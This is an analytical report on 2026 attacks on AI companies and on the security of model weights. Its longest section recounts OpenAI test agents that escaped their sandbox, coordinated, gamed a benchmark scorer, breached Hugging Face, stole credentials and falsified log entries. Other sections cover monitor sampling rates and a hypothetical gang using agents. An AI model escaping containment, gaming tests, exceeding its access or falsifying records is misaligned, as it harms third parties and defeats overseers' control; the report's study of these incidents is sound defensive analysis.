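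Google has also seen scripts that look for exposed servers running Ollama, a program that lets people run models on their own machines. Le Café du Geek reports that the attackers then install models of their choice, leaving the owner to pay for the computing power. This would suit someone who wants to run an open-weight model without a provider monitoring its use.

The large numbers reflect how much interest attackers have in AI servers, but they are totals of attempts, and a scanner may make thousands of attempts without getting in anywhere. They also aren't evidence that AI ran the campaign, because ordinary scripts have scanned the internet for unprotected machines for decades.

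### Copying a model through its public interface

A competitor can use distillation to imitate a model without entering the developer's network, because distillation requires only the model's answers to a large number of questions. When someone does this without the developer's permission, security researchers also call it model extraction. Unlike a stolen copy of the weights, the imitation may lack some of the original's abilities.

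Google (2026) said in February that it had seen and stopped frequent extraction attempts by private-sector entities around the world. It considered these attempts a form of corporate espionage and expected other firms with AI models to face them too. Google disabled accounts connected to this and other malicious activity, but did not say how much of Gemini's ability anyone had copied.

iAfrica's account of the findings explains that the copiers abused legitimate access to the model. This makes them difficult to stop, because any one of their questions could come from an ordinary customer. A provider has to look for patterns across many requests and accounts, and a patient copier can spread the work out. Stronger limits would also inconvenience paying customers with a legitimate reason to send many requests.

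This copying is a cyberattack if the copier breaks into an account with a stolen key, but not if they pay for access and break the terms of use. Google does not report that the copiers used AI agents, and a simple script can send questions and save answers. The copying shows that competitors want what AI companies have, but it is weak evidence for AI-powered attacks.

In the same announcement, Google said it had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups. These are skilled, persistent attackers, many of which work for states. The statement covers what Google could see up to February 2026, and a state that wanted a model might prefer to target the developer's employees or suppliers.

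### Break-ins at the companies themselves

In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but decided not to announce the breach publicly because the intruder had not taken information about customers or partners. Its executives believed that the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

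The newspaper reported no evidence that the intruder used AI, but the case shows that an outsider can learn a laboratory's research secrets without gaining access to its models.

In April 2026, Anthropic released a finished model, Mythos Preview, only to selected companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, and had used the model regularly since then. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person. The Next Web adds that the group, which gathers information about unreleased models, supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

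Two weaknesses outside Anthropic helped the group. Fortune (2026), summarising Bloomberg's report, says one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also worked out where to find the model from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from another supplier, Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. This information made it easier for the group to misuse its access through the contractor.

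Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and had no evidence that the access had affected its own core systems or gone beyond that supplier. Bloomberg's reporting indicates that the group that gained access did not use the model for cyberattacks, and does not suggest that the group used AI to gain access.

The group's apparent restraint limited the harm, but the same route would have given a hostile user a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Restricting a model reduces the number of people who can use it, but outsiders could still reach it through any partner or contractor with access. This weakens the case that a limited release gives defenders a reliable head start.

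Two later break-ins had different aims. The October 2026 intrusion at OpenCode exposed customers' model keys. In July, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, though no one had ordered them to attack it.

### Theft of model weights

No frontier laboratory is known to have lost the weights of a leading model in any of these incidents. The intruder at OpenAI gained access to discussions, the Mythos Preview group could use the model but had no copy of it, and LLMjackers rent out access that ends when the victim revokes the key. Weights have leaked once or twice by RAND's count, but someone who received the files legitimately can leak them without a break-in.

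The extortionists who threatened health care, media and technology firms in 2026 claimed to have proprietary models. A threat to publish a model is weaker evidence of theft than a published model, because extortionists have reason to exaggerate what they hold. The firms are also not frontier laboratories, and their models may be small and built for a particular business.

The lack of a public case is only limited reassurance. OpenAI's 2023 breach stayed out of the news for more than a year, though the company knew about it. A state that stole weights would have strong reasons to keep quiet and run the model on its own computers, where outsiders could not see it. The developer might not notice the theft, or might tell only its government.

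The lack of public reports of stolen frontier models is stronger evidence that no criminal market in them exists than that no state has obtained one. Criminals usually want to sell what they steal or demand money for it, and both make a theft more likely to come to light. A criminal market would also be difficult to hide for long, because buyers and investigators could test what was on sale.

### Google's judgement that frontier models resist attack

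In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that frontier models remained "highly resilient to direct compromise", but that the software connecting them to data and tools could be vulnerable. It had not seen attackers develop a breakthrough method for bypassing the models' core security. Attackers instead tampered with code libraries and configuration files.

Google's conclusion makes most sense as a statement about taking control of a model or changing how it behaves for other users. It cannot also cover tricking a model into answering one request, which is a much smaller achievement, because the same report describes hackers who told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor when they wanted its help looking for flaws.

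Most of the cases fit this conclusion. TeamPCP changed a gateway, the suspected North Korean group changed a settings file, and the Mythos Preview group found a way to use a model that was working as intended. None of these attackers needed to overcome the model itself.

But this may reflect attackers' choices more than the strength of the models. An attacker who can get in through a poorly secured gateway or agent, or with a stolen key, has no need to attack the model itself. If companies secured these better, attackers would have more reason to try the models directly, and the results would be better evidence of how robust the models are. Google also has a commercial interest in concluding that frontier models are robust, because it develops Gemini.

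The conclusion is also little reassurance about model weights. Weights are files, and their safety depends on the same things as that of other valuable files, such as who has access and whether anyone notices a large transfer. An intruder with an administrator's password could still steal the weights of a model that resists every manipulation attempted through its public interface.

### How the cases measure up to the four-part test

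The LiteLLM compromise hit an AI target, was ordered by someone with hostile intent, and was probably large in scale, but nobody has shown that AI carried it out. Most of the other cases also lack proof that AI carried out the attack.

| Case | AI-run | AI target | Hostile order | Large scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious OpenClaw skills (2026) | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
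| Altered Claude Code settings (2026) | Not reported; AI made the recruiters' photographs | In part: the AI tool was a way into other firms | Yes | Unclear | Help Net Security |
| LLMjacking (2026) | Not shown; one attacker's backdoor used a model | Yes: access to models | Yes | Yes, taken together | TechRadar |
| Probing of AI servers (January 2026) | Not reported | Yes | Yes | Yes in attempts, unclear in losses | Techzine |
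| Copying of Gemini (reported February 2026) | Not reported | Yes | Yes, for commercial gain | Frequent, with unknown losses | Google |
| OpenAI's internal forum (2023) | Not reported | Yes | Yes | No | The New York Times |
| Access to Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Not reported | Yes | Doubtful | No | Bloomberg |

LLMjacking comes closest to a full case, but only if all the thefts count together. Different criminals stole from different companies, and the largest known bills, at about $1 million, are serious for a business but don't threaten an AI laboratory. A single coordinated operation in which agents stole access from hundreds of companies would be much stronger evidence.

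AI may have done more of the work in some of these attacks than anyone has been able to show, so "not reported" does not mean "no". Investigators of a supply-chain attack usually have the tampered package and the victims' records, which show what the malware did, but they rarely have the attacker's conversations with a model or the instructions for an agent. The cases still provide good evidence that attackers target AI companies and systems and can succeed with familiar methods.

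## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

The breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented AI-run attack on an AI company, although nobody ordered it. Investigators usually have only the victim's records of an attack, so they can seldom tell how much of the work AI did. In this case, the agents belonged to OpenAI, which had kept their commands, messages and written reasoning. Both companies published detailed accounts, and outside researchers examined many of OpenAI's records.

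### The test and the two models

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving a flag, as in AISI's capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI says in its 26 August technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks. Some of these are probably impossible, because not every flaw can be exploited.

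The breach involved two models. An unreleased research model, which only a few OpenAI employees used, carried out most of the activity. OpenAI had trained it to persist with long tasks and to collaborate with other agents. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

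OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it removed the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. After the breach, OpenAI tested models with its products' instructions and software and found that their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. An ordinary customer's agent is therefore much less likely to start such an attack by accident. The result is less reassuring about hostile users, who would tell the agent to attack.

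Impossible tasks seem to have pushed the agents towards cheating. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join these discussions.

### From 8 to 13 July

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 8 July OpenAI began experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some began leaving messages for one another. Agents also reached the internet through a flaw in an internal software service. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

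Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. But they concluded from ExploitGym's published description that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the cheat would probably have worked on the first day. The agents instead spent several more days looking for ways to fool the scorer, which led them to Hugging Face.

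*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's technical timeline, which begins on 9 July at 02:28 UTC. The agents first took over an outside machine used by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and ran the rest of the campaign from it. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others.

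The break-in started early on Saturday, 11 July. An agent uploaded a malicious dataset, and Hugging Face's servers leaked some of their own credentials when they processed it. Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects and joined in. By the afternoon, about 700 were taking part, and agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrative access to several clusters, which are groups of machines that together run a company's services.

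On 12 July, the agents read private data, collected more credentials and joined Hugging Face's internal network. Early on 13 July, they used that network access to copy source code. Also that day, they altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, which never became part of any released software. The last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC that afternoon, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

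Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from these four and a half days, most of them on a single day. The true number is probably higher, because the company could count only the actions whose records it recovered.

### What the agents reached

OpenAI found that its agents had run commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, internal network and messaging platform. An intruder with all of these could have read employees' conversations, searched the source code for more flaws and come back later.

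Customers lost much less. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or a related benchmark called CyberGym. The agents also read technical records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its platform, or with the software it publishes.

A hostile intruder might have gone further. Anyone able to replace the models on the platform could launch a very large supply-chain attack. The agents edited private source code, but it is unknown whether they could have got a malicious change past the company's reviewers.

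Hugging Face had to rebuild the servers the agents had compromised, replace the stolen credentials and hire forensic specialists. It also advised its users to replace their access keys as a precaution.

### Where the accounts differ

The three main accounts rest on different records, which explains most of their disagreements.

| | Hugging Face, quoted by Schneier | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
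|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Its own logs and some of the agents' logs from the outside machine | Its records of tests and training | About 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | April to July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Attackers | Described as one agent | A collective of agents running on two models | About 700 of the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages |
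| Motive | Stealing the test solutions | Finding or stealing the test solutions | Mainly learning how the scorer worked |

Wijk and colleagues have the best evidence on motive because they read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer it from what the agents did and took. Their explanation also fits the circumstances better, because the agents could already generate flags and many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. Greenblatt adds that some agents did look for solutions to particular tasks, so Hugging Face's explanation was partly right.

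The accounts also conflict over whether the agents falsified their records. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors saw, but Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined.

It is less clear how many outsiders the agents affected. OpenAI's August report focuses on an account at one unnamed company and the machine at Modal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites an earlier update in which OpenAI said the agents had compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. OpenAI may have counted different things in the two statements, since using a stolen credential does not always mean breaking into the company that issued it.

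Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. They warn that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

OpenAI set the period the researchers could examine, and its safeguards and response were outside the review's scope. It could also remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that plane crash investigators have. The review is therefore strong evidence of what the agents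 did, but it does not establish whether OpenAI handled the incident well.

### How Hugging Face noticed and investigated

Hugging Face's system for sorting security alerts, which uses language models, picked out a combination of signals that revealed the intrusion. The agents' last recovered action came nearly 58 hours after they first obtained credentials from a server. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not explain why the response took as long as it did.

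The intrusion took place over a weekend, and one of the company's fixes was to ensure that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Alerts may therefore have appeared before anyone was available to act on them. If so, the weak point was staffing rather than detection, and an attacker could exploit it by choosing a weekend or public holiday.

Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. These agents reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

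Investigators at Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which refused to help. The investigators needed to submit real attack commands and exploits for analysis, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

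Safeguards therefore slowed the defenders in this case but not the attackers, because OpenAI had removed the attackers' safeguards. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards, and advises companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Providers could also verify security teams in advance and give them fuller access, though a criminal who stole a verified account would get it too.

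Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible or whether the attacker had used a commercial or open-weight model. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

OpenAI also did not know at first that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to help revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced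 the connection on 21 July.

The companies identified the source only because both had records and were willing to compare them. If a hostile group had run the agents on its own computers, Hugging Face might still not know who was responsible.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised there was no need to stop it.

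On 4 July, the agents used the internal software service so heavily that it crashed. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrative control of it. The responders took the service offline, fixed the flaws they had found and reported one to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the following day.

OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication at the time. Its staff repaired the service, which suggests that they saw a software fault but missed the warning about the agents using it. Such repairs would have stopped an intruder who knew only one way in, but the agents kept looking for others.

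OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff who received one let the test continue.

After the Hugging Face breach, the agents went further into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents gained administrative control of a cluster in its research environment and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products. The incident shows how much an intruder might achieve at a frontier laboratory after getting control of agents already running there. It does not show that an outsider could have gained the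 same access, because these agents started inside the company.

### What the breach implies about hostile attacks

OpenAI concluded that attackers would deliberately use groups of agents in this way, and called such attacks a "credible near-term threat" to companies. It expects these attacks to be more sophisticated than the one its own agents carried out. OpenAI has some interest in this view, because a breach that reveals a new threat to everyone reflects less badly on the company than one that better supervision would have prevented. However, the records support much of OpenAI's view.

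The breach shows that agents can break into a working AI company. In simulated attack tests, researchers build the target and can make it easier to break into than they intended, but Hugging Face's systems weren't built as a test. The agents found unreported flaws, combined them with stolen credentials and adapted to a large, unfamiliar system, all without a person choosing the target or any of the steps.

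The developer Willison (2026) considers the attack very sophisticated. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the techniques were known and only the speed and autonomy were new. Both can be right, since skilled human intruders also mostly combine known techniques. If SANS is right, familiar precautions such as short-lived credentials and strict limits on what each account can do would still help, as long as they work at machine speed.

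OpenAI also found that the agents rarely gave up on a task, and that one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed on its own. To get results that would help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test. An attacker who runs many agents could use them the same way and would lose nothing when one failed.

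However, the agents also duplicated work and got into conflicts, and in the period the researchers examined, they never found a reliable way to fool the scorer. They could have gained more by submitting the flags they already had. A hostile operator who checked on them occasionally could have corrected that mistake, so agents may be able to do more under human direction than they did in this breach.

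The breach also leaves important questions open because no hostile planner was behind it. The agents were looking for information about a test, so the breach provides little evidence on whether agents could find a company's model weights and move them out unnoticed. It is also unclear how well a commercial model would follow a hostile plan of this length without help.

An outside attacker would not have the resources that OpenAI's agents had. The model behind most of the attack had not been released, and it ran without safeguards and with a lot of computing power. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, contributed much less. An agent running it repeated the break-in on another Hugging Face server but failed to reach more of the system from there. The case that an attacker could do the same with a publicly available model is therefore weaker, and it depends on how soon criminals and states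 get models as capable as OpenAI's unreleased one.

On the other hand, a hostile attacker could skip one of the hardest parts, which was getting out of the test environment that OpenAI had built to hold its agents. An attacker's agents would start on the open internet. The user credentials that helped OpenAI's agents get into Hugging Face were also public, so anyone could have found them.

The attack was noisy, because the agents performed thousands of actions in a few days and stored some of what they took in public places. Hugging Face noticed and shut them out, which suggests that a well-defended company can catch agents that behave like this. But it caught them after they had copied source code and credentials, so an attacker who wanted only those would already have succeeded.

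The defenders may not deserve all the credit for containing the attack, either. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended around the start of 12 July, more than a day before the last recovered action. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but a determined attacker would have started new agents. After the runs ended, activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply, partly because the agents had found little of use about the scorer.

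Together, the records are strong evidence that agents can breach a company like Hugging Face, but weak evidence about whether they could steal from the best-protected parts of a frontier laboratory. They can't show how likely a hostile attack is, because that depends on people's intentions and access to models.

### Other developers and AISI

Test agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google also caused breaches in 2026, so the Hugging Face case was not the product of one unusual model or one badly run test. These cases add to the evidence that agents can attack real systems, but as at Hugging Face, nobody had ordered a hostile attack.

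AISI had the same problem in its July test on the live internet, where agents took unauthorised actions in about 8 percent of runs. The share at OpenAI was probably smaller, because if the company launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most 3.5 percent of them.

AISI's percentage counts any unauthorised action, while the OpenAI figure covers one particular attack. But the OpenAI case shows that a small share of agents can be enough. When a developer runs tens of thousands of agents that can find one another, a few percent of them form a team larger than most companies' security staff.

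The LessWrong version of the review describes one agent that learned of the attack but declined to join because it judged the activity to be malicious. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, usually reasoning that it would help other agents.

### Legal consequences

It is unclear how the law applies to a break-in that nobody ordered. Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the breach to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment and spread across the early internet in 1988. A commenter on his post replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

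In August, a group of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In September, a public-interest law group sued the company, arguing that it is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

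In the most important suit so far, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI on 16 November of misleading the public about its safety practices and creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or harms a community. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

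The complaint says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. One alleged incident took place on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The complaint says OpenAI detected an agent outside its test environment within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened.

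OpenAI has replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company says it has investigated the breach openly and strengthened its safeguards.

California is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

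## Assessments of how well AI developers are protected

Whether hostile agents could steal a frontier model depends largely on the defences around its weights, which outsiders can rarely inspect. Specialists often describe those defences using a scale that RAND published in 2024. On that scale, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have roughly enough protection against organised criminals but too little against the strongest states.

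### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a software flaw, stealing a password or finding a less protected copy of the files. A few are specific to AI, such as distillation. The rest include eavesdropping on equipment, tampering with suppliers, bribing or blackmailing employees, and entering the building, in the extreme case with soldiers. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations.

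Strong protection against one method of attack does little against another. RAND mentions the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch had been available for more than two years.

RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by their money, skill, staff, existing access and infrastructure. Each class can do everything the class below it can. The five security levels correspond to the five classes, so a system at SL3 should probably stop attackers of the third class and below.

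| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | A second check after the password, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard, two independent layers of security |
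| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, isolated storage for the weights, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

A company at SL3 has to assume the attacker starts with some unexpected advantage, such as a zero-day or a job at the company. At SL4, it also stops relying on software for its most important protections and builds them into hardware, which may mean redesigning data centres. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

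The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND settled such disagreements by seeking a reasonable compromise, so the upper levels are informed judgements, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

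### The December 2026 ratings

According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter for its 4 December 2026 report, which placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) summarises the finding as insufficient protection against sophisticated attacks by state-backed hackers.

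The word of two unnamed people is weak evidence for a judgement that should cover hundreds of separate measures. The rating uses RAND's scale, but that doesn't mean RAND inspected either company. RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. No company can therefore be certified at SL3, and two competent assessors could disagree about the same laboratory. "Just below" could mean that a laboratory is missing some paperwork, or that it has an extra copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

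Reaching SL3 should be feasible fairly soon. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, divides SL3 into 262 controls against 31 methods of attack and estimates that a company could phase them in within 6 to 12 months. On that estimate, a company that started from scratch on the day of publication would finish between February and August 2027. SL5 has no comparable timetable, and RAND expected some of its measures to take years.

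### What the developers say about themselves

Anthropic's own statements agree with the anonymous ratings and are better evidence. The company calls its current protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a term from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). ASL-3 is separate from RAND's SL3, though both are aimed at similar attackers. When Anthropic introduced the protections, it described them as security against non-state attackers and expected its first version to be imperfect.

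The forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the policy's list of attackers that Anthropic means to stop. The list includes organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but it leaves out employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to cover insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

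In August 2026, Anthropic published a long review of its safety, the *Risk Report* (2026). A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that, according to an appendix, Anthropic's security claims do not cover states that chain together new zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. The admission about its own security is credible because a company has little reason to invent a weakness. The claim about competitors is weaker evidence because Anthropic can't see their defences in detail.

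The appendix lists ten controls meant to protect the weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, a list of permitted programs, and hourly identity checks for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without revealing which six. There are good reasons to hide weaknesses from attackers, but outsiders can't be sure that any particular control works as fully as its name suggests.

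The forum post argues that Anthropic probably fails to meet its own commitments, including the one to withstand corporate spies. An attacker could steal a laboratory's weights from the least secure place that holds a copy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company is adding computing power from several providers whose security is not equally mature. If one of them were careless, Anthropic's internal controls might not protect the weights.

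Anthropic also monitors how its staff and their agents use its models, which could expose an intruder who had taken over an agent. One monitor checks 25 percent of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal requests that involve tools. If those other requests were selected independently, an intruder who made 100 of them would have about an 18 percent chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.998^100), rising to about 86 percent after 1,000. The monitor would still have to recognise a checked request as harmful.

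In one incident described in the risk report, an agent that Anthropic wasn't monitoring deleted many jobs, apparently by mistake, on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff noticed only because the jobs were gone, so an intruder who did no damage might have gone undetected. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the deletion, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

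Outsiders have examined little of this. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the whole document but had not done so.

Anthropic recommends more for the industry than it says it has achieved. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company's rewritten policy urges developers to guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work in August. The move shows effort, but its results may take months to appear.

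OpenAI's security measures are known mainly from a 2025 Financial Times report. According to Babel's Ukrainian summary of that report, OpenAI keeps much of its technology on systems cut off from the internet and uses fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms. To protect its model weights, it blocks all internet connections except those specifically approved. OpenAI also hired a security chief from Palantir, a software company that works for the US government, and appointed a retired general to its board to oversee cybersecurity.

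Some of these measures resemble those at SL4 and SL5, but a developer that has them can still rate near SL3. RAND's levels are cumulative, so an isolated system does not make up for missing basics elsewhere. A developer may also have a rule without enforcing it everywhere. OpenAI's test agents reached the internet before they attacked Hugging Face, so the rule on connections either did not apply to their environment or failed there.

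### A criminal group with AI agents

RAND wrote its security levels with human attackers in mind. To see what AI changes, suppose a gang of a dozen skilled criminals wants to steal the weights of a frontier model from a laboratory that fully meets SL3. By definition, the laboratory should probably stop them. Then suppose the gang obtains AI agents that can find zero-days, as GPT-6 Astra did in tests, and enough stolen computing power to run hundreds of these agents.

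AI makes the search for flaws much easier. The gang, which might once have examined a few programs closely, can now examine the laboratory's public services, its suppliers' products and the open-source code that both use. RAND treats a large stock of zero-days as a mark of state attackers and gives it as a reason for SL4's extra layers. SL3 allows for an attacker with a zero-day, but a gang with a dozen would be a more capable attacker than one with a single zero-day.

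The gang can also move faster. It can turn a new patch into an attack before the laboratory has installed the patch, and an agent that finds a password can try it elsewhere within seconds. SL3 calls for very frequent updates and constant automated checks for unusual behaviour. The checks help only if someone can act on an alert in time, including at night.

A shortage of staff used to limit how many operations the gang could run. RAND estimates the feasibility of a single operation, and notes that repeated attempts make a success more likely. It says the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. Agents could bring a gang closer to that number, though perhaps not to that quality. Anthropic thinks this broader effect is more dangerous than the mass production of exploits, because attackers can do more in less time with fewer resources.

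AI agents do little to weaken other barriers. An agent cannot walk into a data centre or plant a listening device, although it could help to deceive a guard. It can write a persuasive message to an employee and perhaps work out who needs money, but an employee who takes a bribe still needs a colleague's approval to reach the weights. An agent cannot operate on an isolated network unless someone carries it in or finds a hidden connection. However, isolation is of limited use for a model on sale, because customers reach it over the internet.

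Limits on outgoing data remain especially effective against AI agents. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the systems that store them can send out no more than 1 megabyte a second. However clever the agents were, copying everything would take about 23 days unless they got around the limit, for instance by finding another copy. Defenders would have much longer to notice the copying than to notice most of the agents' other activities.

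The number of independent layers matters more when attackers use agents. Suppose that without agents, the gang has a 10 percent chance of getting through any one layer, and so a 1 percent chance of getting through both of SL3's layers. If agents raise the chance per layer to 50 percent, the gang has a 25 percent chance of getting through SL3's two layers, about 6 percent for SL4's four, and 0.4 percent for SL5's eight. Its real chances would be higher than these figures, because layers may share software or an administrator and are rarely fully independent.

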